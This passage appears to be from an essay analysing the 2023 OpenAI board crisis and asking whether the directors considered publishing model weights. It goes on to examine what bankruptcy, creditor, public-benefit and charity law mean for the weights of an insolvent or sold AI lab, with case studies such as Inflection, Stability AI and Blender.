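On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had fired Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

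Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He said under oath in October 2025 that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. At the outside directors' request he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The directors kept their plan from Microsoft too. Nadella testified that nobody warned him about the firing or ever gave him a clear reason for it, as reported in The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*

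Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, 747 employees, 97% of the staff, had signed the letter threatening to follow them. The signers wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Sutskever signed too, although he was one of the directors they told to resign.

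Murati later testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board for a fuller explanation. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo.

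The staff had a great deal of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The firing put that sale in doubt, though it went ahead early in 2024. While Microsoft was discussing hiring the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares, according to Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The lower figure is almost twice the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. It comes to about $32 million per employee, though a few very large holdings probably account for much of the total.

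If the staff had accepted Nadella's offer and Microsoft had not paid for their OpenAI shares, they would have lost most of their wealth. Their threat to leave therefore served them best if it worked and they never had to carry it out.

### Was the dispute about safety?

The directors have consistently said that they fired Altman because they couldn't trust him. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported from the trial, in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. After leaving the board, she wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

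But many of the directors' complaints about Altman's honesty concerned safety. McCauley agreed in her deposition that six issues had contributed to the decision, and four of them involved safety oversight. She said Altman had delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board, had wrongly told the directors that a safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, and had failed to tell them about a test of GPT-4 in India that began without the panel's review. She also said he had misreported legal advice on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board.

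Heath adds that the directors had considered several safety researchers for the board, including Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI's Foundation later appointed in 2026. Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups. So the directors were trying to keep a kind of supervision they thought safety required, though they were not trying to stop a particular model. The crisis is therefore a reasonable test of how safety-minded directors behave, but a poor test of how people behave when they think a model is about to cause a catastrophe.

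### The proposed merger with Anthropic

Testimony from Sutskever and Toner shows that the directors considered at least three options: keeping Altman out and finding a new chief executive, merging OpenAI with Anthropic, or reinstating Altman and resigning. They tried the first before settling on the third. The merger is the most revealing option because it would have handed OpenAI's models to a competitor.

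Toner told the other directors about the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. Sutskever didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach, but he understood that Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a second call, on which Anthropic expressed excitement but raised practical difficulties. The Information notes that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of a company he had left in 2020 after disagreements over how to run it. Toner confirmed at the trial that the board had discussed the merger and appointing Amodei. She thought it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", Lopatto reported for The Verge.

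Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and gave no reason except that he didn't want the companies to merge. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, that none opposed it, and that Toner seemed the keenest. He was recalling this two years later, as an opponent of the merger, and he qualified much of it. He testified that the talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic had raised, but he didn't know what they were.

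Some of the obstacles to a merger with Anthropic are easy to guess. Large American mergers normally have to wait 30 days for an antitrust review, and OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave within days. Most of them wanted Altman back and had no obvious reason to prefer Amodei to Shear. Amazon had agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and might not have wanted that money to end up in a company whose technology Microsoft had a licence to use.

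The proposal fits a sincere concern for safety, since the directors would have been giving a powerful model to people they thought would be careful with it. But it would also have removed one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, which a company trying to limit competition would want. The main evidence against the commercial reading is that OpenAI's board proposed to let Anthropic's leaders take over. A board that wanted market power would more naturally have bought Anthropic.

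OpenAI's lawyer suggested another explanation while questioning Sutskever. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that praised Anthropic, and she had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei. Toner may therefore have favoured Anthropic partly because she knew and trusted people connected with it. That would not make her concern about safety insincere, but it weakens the merger talks as evidence that the directors had looked for the company that would handle OpenAI's technology most safely, especially since they seem to have considered only Anthropic.

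### "Consistent with the mission"

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it "even more directly than that". The staff quoted the remark against the board in their letter, and it is what the board's critics remember Toner for best.

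Toner explained the remark in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that December. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, one of OpenAI's lawyers had told her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately. Toner considered this an intimidation tactic. She argued that the non-profit's mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, which did not by definition require the business selling ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She also said the directors had fired Altman to strengthen OpenAI.

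This was a defensible statement of the directors' duties. They ran a charity that controlled a business, and a charity can lose a business and still pursue its purpose. Sutskever, who had changed sides by then, said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but thought it "definitely" would not have done so in November 2023.

The remark shows that at least one director didn't think she had to preserve OpenAI's commercial value in all circumstances. In the release inequality, she would have put a low value on the lost rent. But she would not necessarily have published GPT-4. A director can accept the end of a company because she thinks its technology is dangerous, and the same belief would be a reason to keep the model's weights from the public. Destroying OpenAI would not have destroyed GPT-4, since Microsoft had a licence and was about to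 hire the people who knew how to use it.

### The promise to assist a rival

The charter OpenAI published in April 2018 puts safety ahead of OpenAI's own survival as a competitor in one situation. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise is meant to address the danger that companies will race to build the technology without taking enough precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

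Anthropic did not clearly meet that condition in November 2023. Its best model, Claude 2, was generally weaker than GPT-4, so OpenAI had no leader to assist. The directors are not known to have invoked the clause when they considered the merger. Still, under both the clause and the merger, a lab worried about a race would reduce the number of racers and put its resources behind people it trusts.

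That logic favors a transfer over publication. If OpenAI had given Anthropic GPT-4's weights and training methods, Anthropic would have gained an advantage over Google, Meta and every other developer, which it could have used to spend more time on safety. Publishing the same material would have given it to every developer at once and made the race closer. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less in future.

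A critic could reply that this principle is convenient for the labs, because it lets them present the concentration of their technology in one or two companies as a public service and makes the companies themselves the judges of who is safety-conscious. If Anthropic and OpenAI had merged, customers would have had one fewer supplier whether or not anyone became safer. The directors can therefore still be accused of limiting competition despite the clause, but it does show that OpenAI had a published safety reason for preferring a transfer years before ChatGPT gave it much revenue to protect.

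In 2023 the charter's clause about assisting a competitor had some legal support, because investors in OpenAI's subsidiary had agreed that the charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI replaced that subsidiary with a public benefit corporation in 2025, and a rival that wanted help has no obvious way to enforce the promise. OpenAI has not announced that any project has triggered the clause, and in 2026 it was competing with Anthropic for the same customers and investors. OpenAI's leaders decide whether a competitor is close enough to success and careful enough to deserve assistance, so they can keep competing indefinitely without clearly breaking the promise.

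### Did anyone consider publishing the weights?

No director is known to have proposed publishing GPT-4, GPT-3 or any other model during the crisis. Sutskever described the merger talks, the argument over Toner's remark and his own change of mind, but no discussion of a release. Toner didn't mention one either in her accounts of the board's options.

This silence has a little value as evidence because Musk's lawyers had a reason to break it. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning a charitable mission that he said included open source, and testified that he had given the company money because of that mission. A director who had suggested publishing the models and been overruled by Altman's allies would have been a very useful witness for him.

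But the silence proves little, because the court unsealed only parts of the depositions and the lawyers asked mainly about Altman's conduct and the reasons for removing him. Sutskever's lawyer repeatedly objected that even those questions were irrelevant. Sutskever couldn't remember who had raised the merger or why it had failed, so he could easily have forgotten a suggestion that someone made once on a call and nobody took up.

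The directors also had practical reasons not to spend time on the idea. Few of them, if any, could have posted the weights without help, and nearly all the employees who could have helped had signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 was an obstacle to releasing even that older and much less dangerous model. The directors also still hoped to save OpenAI. They were looking for a new chief executive, and releasing the weights would have given away much of what that person would be hired to run.

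They had no formal instruction to publish either, because OpenAI had removed the words about open source from its founding certificate. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the company made this change publicly in 2022 and that it had stopped being open source to avoid accelerating competitors. That explanation fits both accounts of OpenAI's motives, since a company can want slower competitors because it fears a race or because it wants their customers.

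Messages that OpenAI's leaders exchanged in 2022 are less ambiguous. The leaders were worried about Stability AI, a company that gave away an image generator. Sutskever complained that OpenAI treated open source as a "side show" and was "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati replied that bringing the technology to as many people as possible would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. This is good evidence of a commercial motive, but it contradicts the critics' conclusion. Sutskever and Murati saw releasing technology as a way to weaken a rival, so a lab may sometimes publish a model because it wants to limit competition.

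On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had owed the public more openness. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

### Three explanations of the five days

Besides the commercial and safety explanations, the crisis suggests a third, which is that employees and investors wanted to protect the value of their shares and had enough power to get their way.

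| What happened | Keeping competitors out | Fear of dangerous AI | Protecting the value of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors fired Altman during preparations for a share sale | Poor fit | Partial fit, since they cited his honesty | Poor fit |
| The directors considered a merger led by Anthropic | Partial fit, since it would have removed a rival | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Almost all the staff threatened to leave | Neutral | Weak fit | Good fit |
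| The directors gave in | Neutral | Possible fit | Good fit |
| Nobody published the weights | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit |

The last row matters most for Gupta's question, but it doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. Profit-seekers and safety advocates would both have kept GPT-4 secret, as they would any frontier model, and employees hoping to sell their shares would have objected to giving away the product that made those shares valuable.

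The first two rows count against the idea that the directors were protecting a commercial advantage. They removed a successful chief executive without warning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, whose president had told its board in January that the partnership could earn it $92 billion. They then considered putting a competitor in charge. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were independent directors, who were supposed to have no financial interest in OpenAI, so they had much less to lose than the staff. That makes their indifference to OpenAI's market value easier to believe, but it also means they sacrificed less by acting on it.

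Sutskever is a better test because he had about $4 billion in vested shares. He voted to fire Altman anyway, and he testified that he wasn't worried about losing his equity the next day. Within three days he had signed the letter to bring Altman back, because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed" otherwise. His vote is strong evidence that money didn't control him, unless he failed to foresee the danger to the company. That is possible, since he testified that he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Signing the letter protected both the company he had helped build and his fortune, so it doesn't show which he cared about more. When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

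The desire to protect shares explains the staff's ultimatum well, but it isn't the only plausible motive. Many employees liked Altman, nobody had given them a convincing reason for his removal, and refusing to sign became harder as the number of signatures grew. Some probably believed that OpenAI's work was good for the world and that the board was about to wreck it. We can't tell from the letter which of these motives its 747 signers had, and most of them may have had several.

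Even the directors' surrender has a plausible safety explanation. If they had held out, most of the staff might have moved to Microsoft, which already had rights to the models and had no non-profit board that could put safety ahead of profit. Giving in kept the researchers under the non-profit and D'Angelo on its board. A safety-minded director could reasonably prefer that outcome, even though it left Altman with more power than before. The simpler explanation is that the directors had lost control of OpenAI and had only their resignations left to bargain with.

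The crisis also shows a problem with the word "leaders" in the critics' argument. Altman had asked the Senate to license AI companies, but the directors who had just fired him held the formal authority to publish OpenAI's models that weekend. We can therefore infer very little about what Toner or McCauley would have done with the weights from evidence about why Altman wanted regulation, or about Altman from the directors' conduct.

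The five days also differed from a real collapse. OpenAI was losing its people, but GPT-4 was still probably the best model in the world and several companies would have paid a great deal for it, so the rent at stake was near its peak. A lab that runs out of money after its models have fallen behind would face a different choice, and the people making it might be creditors who had never thought about AI safety.

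## What happens to models when a lab is insolvent or sold

A company that closes for good and sells nothing can't profit from keeping competitors out, so its lost rent in the release inequality is zero and it no longer has the commercial motive that critics attribute to safety-focused labs. But few companies close that way. When a lab runs out of money, its creditors want its assets sold, and secret weights may be the most valuable asset it has. A buyer pays according to the profit it expects, so secrecy and barriers to entry both raise the price. In a sale, then, the commercial motive remains, though lenders and investors may now have it more than the founders do.

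Bankruptcy does not make a lab's models any safer, so the fear of misuse remains. A chief executive who hopes that a buyer will hire her team also has a strong reason not to release the models the buyer is about to pay for.

A lab could become insolvent suddenly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring against AI catastrophes, estimated that an unexpected liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt several AI start-ups and leave the victims only partly paid. It suggested that Anthropic might survive by raising more money, and by late 2026 Anthropic had enough cash to pay without doing so. If a smaller lab went bankrupt, its victims would join the other creditors, and their compensation could depend on selling the model that had hurt them.

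### What publication would cost the creditors

Suppose a lab owes $2 billion and its only valuable asset is the weights of its best model. A buyer would pay $3 billion for the weights while they are secret but only $0.5 billion once anyone can download them, perhaps for the model's name and existing customers.

| | Sell the secret weights | Publish, then sell | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
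| Creditors receive | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| Shareholders receive | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| The public can download the model | Only if the buyer publishes it | Yes | No |

A sale pays the creditors in full and leaves $1 billion for the shareholders. If the directors publish the models first, the creditors lose $1.5 billion, and both groups have a reason to sue the directors.

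Suppose a new licensing law makes it harder to train a competing model and raises the price of the secret weights to $3.6 billion. The shareholders get all of the extra $0.6 billion, so leaders who own shares still profit from regulation when the lab is sold. If the lab owed $5 billion, the shares would be worthless with or without the law, and the extra money would go to the creditors. Leaders would then have no share value to protect and might care more about the public, but the lab's creditors would have good reason to watch what the leaders do with the weights.

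### Directors of an insolvent company

While a company is solvent, its directors ordinarily run it for the shareholders. Once it is insolvent, they owe their duties to the company for the benefit of everyone with a claim on what is left, which now includes creditors, according to the Delaware court decision *Quadrant Structured Products Company, Ltd. v. Vincent Vertin* (Laster, 2015). Under that decision, a company is insolvent if its debts exceed the reasonable market value of its assets, or if it can't pay its debts when they are due. The directors' duties don't change as the company approaches insolvency, because Delaware law no longer recognises a "zone of insolvency". Creditors can sue the directors only on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company.

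Directors of an insolvent company don't have to close it, and they aren't liable for further losses if they honestly believed it could recover. Athilon, the company in the case, had sold protection against loan defaults before the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 its debts exceeded its assets by $513 million. The court dismissed a complaint that the directors had adopted a riskier investment strategy, but later let a creditor pursue claims that they had favoured Athilon's owner.

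Shareholders of an insolvent AI lab have nothing left to lose, so they might want it to rush out a poorly tested model that could save the company.

Giving the model away is much harder to defend. As Laster noted, directors act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue a purpose other than the company's best interests. Directors of an ordinary company who gave away a $3 billion asset for the good of humanity would fit that description.

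### Lenders and the auction

Some lenders hold a lien, which is a right to take particular assets if the company doesn't pay. A lender with a lien on a lab's weights would normally forbid the lab to publish them. Such lenders can also decide when a company fails. In May 2025 Viola Credit seized $37 million from the accounts of Builder.ai, a London company that promised to build apps with AI, and left it with about $5 million. Builder.ai announced within weeks that it was insolvent.

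A company in bankruptcy may keep its managers and try to reorganise, or a trustee may take over and sell everything. Either way, selling a major asset requires the court's approval. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* requires notice and a hearing, so creditors can object before the weights are sold. The court can let the buyer take an asset free of other people's claims under certain conditions, such as when the price exceeds the total value of the liens on it. Unless a court pauses the sale during an appeal, a buyer who acted in good faith keeps the asset even if the appeal succeeds.

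A lender with a lien can usually bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. If a cloud company had lent the lab in the example its $2 billion, secured on the weights, it could bid that amount, and another bidder would have to offer more in cash. So the supplier of a lab's computers could end up owning its models. Bankruptcy also shortens the antitrust waiting period for large mergers from the usual 30 days to 15, although officials can extend it.

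These provisions don't require anyone to check whether the buyer will be careful with a dangerous model. Export controls may still keep the weights from some buyers, and the government can review a sale to a foreign company. When the American battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction and the US government approved the purchase, but A123's military business went to an American buyer. A domestic buyer would not face this kind of review, even if it planned to cut the safety team.

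The buyer may also get less than it expects. According to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, courts have yet to settle how they will treat weights and AI licences. The problems it describes are real, though a law firm with bankruptcy clients has an interest in stressing such uncertainty. Many licences for training data forbid transfer. A distressed company may also have cut its security budget, which weakens its claim that the weights are a trade secret and makes them easier to steal and post. A company that has licensed someone else's secret weights can probably keep using them even if the bankrupt owner tries to cancel the contract, and a sale generally doesn't remove that right. Microsoft would therefore probably keep its rights to OpenAI's models if OpenAI went bankrupt, whoever bought OpenAI's assets.

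### Assets given away before bankruptcy

Leaders might try to avoid the auction by publishing the weights shortly before they file for bankruptcy. The U.S. Code lets a trustee undo transfers from the two years before the filing, mainly when the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or when it received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was insolvent or became insolvent because of the transfer. State laws often reach back about four years.

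The lab in the example was solvent before publication, with $3 billion of assets and $2 billion of debt. Publication would have made it insolvent and brought in nothing, so the trustee wouldn't need to prove bad intent. The law has an exception for gifts to charity, but it covers only cash and financial instruments given by individuals, so it wouldn't protect a company that publishes its weights.

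Publishing the weights would destroy the secrecy a buyer would have paid for. The trustee couldn't recover it from everyone who had downloaded the file, so the directors would be the obvious people to sue. They could argue that publication isn't a transfer, since the lab still has its copy, and no court seems to have decided that question for model weights. Publishing after the bankruptcy filing would be worse for them, because it would need the court's permission.

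### What public benefit status adds

Directors of a public benefit corporation can better defend themselves against one of these claims, because serving the public benefit is harder to call bad faith. They also have more choice about the buyer. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for the shareholders, a rule called *Revlon* after a 1986 case. On 29 July 2026, in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park, a Delaware court held for the first time that this rule doesn't bind directors of public benefit corporations, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). Their usual duty to balance interests applies instead.

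Practical Law (2020) lists creditors among the people whose interests directors must weigh, which limits what the directors can do for everyone else. Suppose a careless buyer offers $3 billion for the lab in the example and a careful one offers $2.4 billion. Either offer would pay the creditors in full, so the directors could take the lower one at the shareholders' expense if they were well informed and had no personal stake. If the careful buyer offered only $1.8 billion, the creditors would lose $0.2 billion, and a bankruptcy court would be unlikely to approve the sale over their objections.

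The July ruling concerned a financing that changed control of a company and leaves the law on insolvency unclear. Hampson (2022), in *Bankruptcy & the Benefit Corporation*, observed that scholars had not fully explored what happens when a benefit corporation files for bankruptcy. But the rules on giving away assets don't mention a company's purpose, so public benefit status would probably help the directors more against shareholders than against a bankruptcy trustee.

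A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware required a supermajority of shareholders to approve this until 2020, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Musk's xAI, founded as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, had given up the status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. New owners could do the same before selling to the highest bidder.

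### A charity's assets

A charity has no shareholders, but state attorneys general enforce the purposes for which its directors may use its property. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission (San Jose Inside, *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*).

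These limits survive bankruptcy. Creditors can't force a charity into bankruptcy, and if it files on its own, the U.S. Code lets it transfer property only as the ordinary law on charities permits. An attorney general could therefore oppose a sale that the creditors wanted. This protection covers what the charity owns, such as its shares in a subsidiary, but the subsidiary's creditors can claim models that the subsidiary owns.

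OpenAI agreed to more specific limits in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's veto over major transactions covers liquidating the corporation or selling its material assets. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice, with all the important facts, before it consents to a change of control. That is four times as long as the board had in the 2023 crisis.

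The agreement also gives the Foundation free access to the corporation's models and research if it reasonably needs them for its mission. But the terms of that access must preserve the value of the intellectual property, which seems to bar the Foundation from using it to publish the weights. Officials were trying to keep the charity from giving up its assets for too little money.

A charity still has the best legal case for publication if it owns the model directly and has paid its debts, because donors may have given it money to distribute the technology. OpenAI's founding commitment to open source would have been good evidence of that purpose until the company removed it.

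### What distressed and sold labs did

Inflection AI is the closest match to the company in the critics' argument. It was a public benefit corporation, and it never published the weights of its main models. One of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman, had called for governments to contain and regulate AI. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but its chatbot, Pi, earned very little. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Investors made a modest profit.

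Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a buyer licenses a start-up's technology and hires its people without buying the company. Inflection stayed in business under new management, selling AI to companies, and kept its models closed. The critics would have predicted that, but someone who feared misuse might have done the same, since Inflection said its newest model was nearly as good as GPT-4. Microsoft already had GPT-4 and probably wanted the people more than the models. If the licence was mainly a way to repay the investors, secrecy may have added little to the price, though neither side would have wanted to test that by publishing the models first.

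Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, a start-up that was building AI to operate other software. Adept had published two small models the previous autumn but not a larger one, which stayed private when its founders left. Two months later Google hired the founders of Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence. Character.AI then planned to rely more on other companies' models, so it would have lost little by giving away its own old ones, but it didn't publish them at the time. That autumn a mother sued the company over her son's suicide, which gave its lawyers a good reason to keep the models closed.

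Stability AI built its reputation on publishing image generators, and its licences show how financial trouble affected that openness. By early 2024 it reportedly owed close to $100 million to cloud providers and other suppliers, and its founder and chief executive left in March. New investors rescued it in June with $80 million, and the suppliers forgave the debts.

| Date | Model | Who could use it commercially |
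|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Anyone, apart from a list of forbidden uses |
| November 2023 | SDXL Turbo | Only companies with a separate agreement |
| Early June 2024, just before the rescue | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Only buyers of a paid licence |
| July 2024, after the rescue | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, under a new licence | Anyone with revenue below $1 million a year, free |
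| October 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | The same |

Stability AI became less open as its money ran out. Lerner and Tirole thought struggling firms would be tempted to open their code, but they had in mind firms with something else to sell, and Stability AI had little besides its models. After users complained, the new owners partly reversed the move away from openness. In October they published a larger model than the one available in June, though they still charged customers who could afford to pay.

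Companies with nothing left to sell have behaved differently. Kite, an AI coding assistant that never found a way to make money, published most of its code online when it shut down in 2022. Kite wasn't a safety-focused lab, and its software was probably harmless, but critics say a failing AI company wouldn't release its work. Coqui, which made AI voices, closed around the end of 2023. It had already published the weights of its best model under a licence that required commercial users to pay, and after it closed they had no one to buy a licence from. A lab that wants its last model to be useful therefore has to choose both the licence and the timing of the release carefully.

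The failures since then provide little evidence about what happens to secret frontier models. Builder.ai's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025, and Baker Donelson calls this the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle. The case mostly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's AI. As of December 2026, no frontier lab that keeps its best models secret is known to have gone through a bankruptcy auction. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all found a rich buyer before they reached that point, so their conduct is evidence about labs that are sold, but only weak evidence about labs that nobody wants to buy.

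### Musk's bid for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.375 billion for the assets of OpenAI's non-profit. Musk said it was time for OpenAI to return to being "the open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was". OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the company was not for sale.

OpenAI was planning to restructure, and the non-profit would have to receive a fair price for anything it gave up. Musk's high bid made a low price harder to justify. His lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) said in court papers that Musk had also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to force an auction of the charity's assets.

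In the same papers, OpenAI called the bid a "sham". It pointed out that the letter contained no evidence of financing and that one investor, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million. It also claimed that Baron said on television that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI and obtain information. This is one side's version in a bitter lawsuit, but the lack of evidence of financing is a serious weakness in an offer of almost $100 billion.

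Musk's promise of open source is also hard to reconcile with the price, because publishing OpenAI's best models would have destroyed much of what the buyers were paying for. xAI, one of the bidders, kept its own newest model closed. Either the investors were willing to lose a great deal of money or they expected "open source" to mean something less than publishing GPT-4 and its successors. The offer shows that a bidder who promises to publish a lab's models may have other reasons for wanting them. The directors' refusal doesn't show that they opposed openness, since Musk was a competitor who was suing them.

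### Software that companies opened under pressure

Netscape announced in January 1998 that it would publish the source code of its browser, shortly after reporting a quarterly loss of $88 million. Microsoft was giving away a competing browser, so Netscape could no longer charge for its own. It still sold software for running websites and ran a popular website, and both would benefit if people kept using a browser that Microsoft didn't control. Publishing the code didn't prevent a sale, and AOL agreed that November to buy the company for $4.2 billion in shares.

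Before publishing its source code, Netscape had to remove code that belonged to other companies and the encryption code that American export controls covered. Programmers in Australia added encryption back within about a day. An owner can take separate parts out of source code, but a model's dangerous knowledge is usually spread through its weights. Removal may also give little protection if outsiders can quickly put the missing part back, as the Australians did.

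Blender, a program for making three-dimensional graphics, is closer to what Gupta wanted, because its owner had already failed. The owner, a Dutch company called Not a Number, closed in early 2002 after its investors gave up on it. Ton Roosendaal, who had created the program, set up a foundation and persuaded the investors to release the code for about 100,000 euros. Users raised the money in seven weeks, and the foundation published the code that October. Blender is still free, and professional film-makers use it.

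The investors were paid, so nobody had to ask whether they should have given the code away. A charity or a group of users could legally do the same with a bankrupt lab by buying the weights at the auction and publishing them. But they would have to outbid everyone who wanted to keep the weights secret. In the example above, that means paying more than $3 billion to own something worth $0.5 billion.

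Mission-minded buyers occasionally win. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a non-profit set up by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki outbid a drug company and bought 23andMe for $305 million. The court appointed someone to look after customers' privacy, because bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information that a company had promised not to transfer. An AI lab's records of its users' conversations would need similar care, whoever bought them.

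A frontier model would be harder to free than Blender was. Competitors would bid billions for it, it could help someone commit a serious crime, and it needs expensive computers to run. Other companies may also have rights to it or to its training data. An old model is a better candidate because its price may have fallen enough for a charity to buy it. But a campaign to buy GPT-3 in 2023 would have had to pay OpenAI and also compensate Microsoft for its exclusive licence.

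### Arrangements a lab could make in advance

A lab's leaders have the most freedom to decide what should happen to its models while the lab can still pay its debts. The simplest option is to promise the weights to a chosen successor if the company fails, but that promise may not be enforceable in bankruptcy. The U.S. Code lets a trustee sell the company's property despite a contract that would take it away because of insolvency, so a clause that takes effect only on bankruptcy is the most likely to fail.

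A licence granted while the lab is healthy has a better chance of surviving insolvency. The lab could give an independent trust a copy of each model and the right to publish it after a fixed date if outside testers find that publication would add little risk. The trust would already have its rights when the lab failed, and the provision that protects Microsoft's licence might protect the trust's too. A bankruptcy trustee could still challenge a recent gift, so the lab would have to act several years before it got into financial trouble. Lenders would object to publication next month, but they would have less reason to object to publication in three years, because a model that will be nearly worthless by then is poor security for a loan anyway.

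Escrow is a familiar version of this. A software company deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to customers if the company goes out of business. Baker Donelson reports that customers increasingly ask for the same protection for model weights. Ordinary escrow gives the model to paying customers, not the public, but the contract could also name a trust. Whoever holds the copy needs to protect it as well as the lab did, which could cost more than most charities can afford if foreign intelligence services want to steal the model.

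The models could also go to a careful competitor. OpenAI's directors considered such a merger in 2023. Creditors would have little reason to object if the competitor paid a fair price. The seller can also attach conditions, but DeepMind's history suggests that they weaken over time. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained an ethics board and a promise that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for more independence from Google and gave up in 2021. In February 2025, Google removed its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. The founders had little power to enforce Google's promises because they had become its employees.

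A government could guard dangerous weights better than a charity, and it has the money to outbid private buyers. But it might use the model for surveillance or war. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the company's leaders would not see the American government as an obviously safer owner. They could reduce the risk by transferring the model to a public body that must store it but may not run it, though a law or a court would have to enforce that limit once the company was gone.

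Deletion suits leaders who think nobody can be trusted with the model. It is the worst outcome for creditors, who would lose even the $0.5 billion that publication would leave them. It would also destroy models that historians or safety researchers might want. Anthropic has instead promised to preserve its weights for as long as the company exists. A lab would probably have to pay its creditors or get their agreement before it could lawfully delete a model. It would also have to persuade every licensee and cloud provider with a copy to delete theirs.
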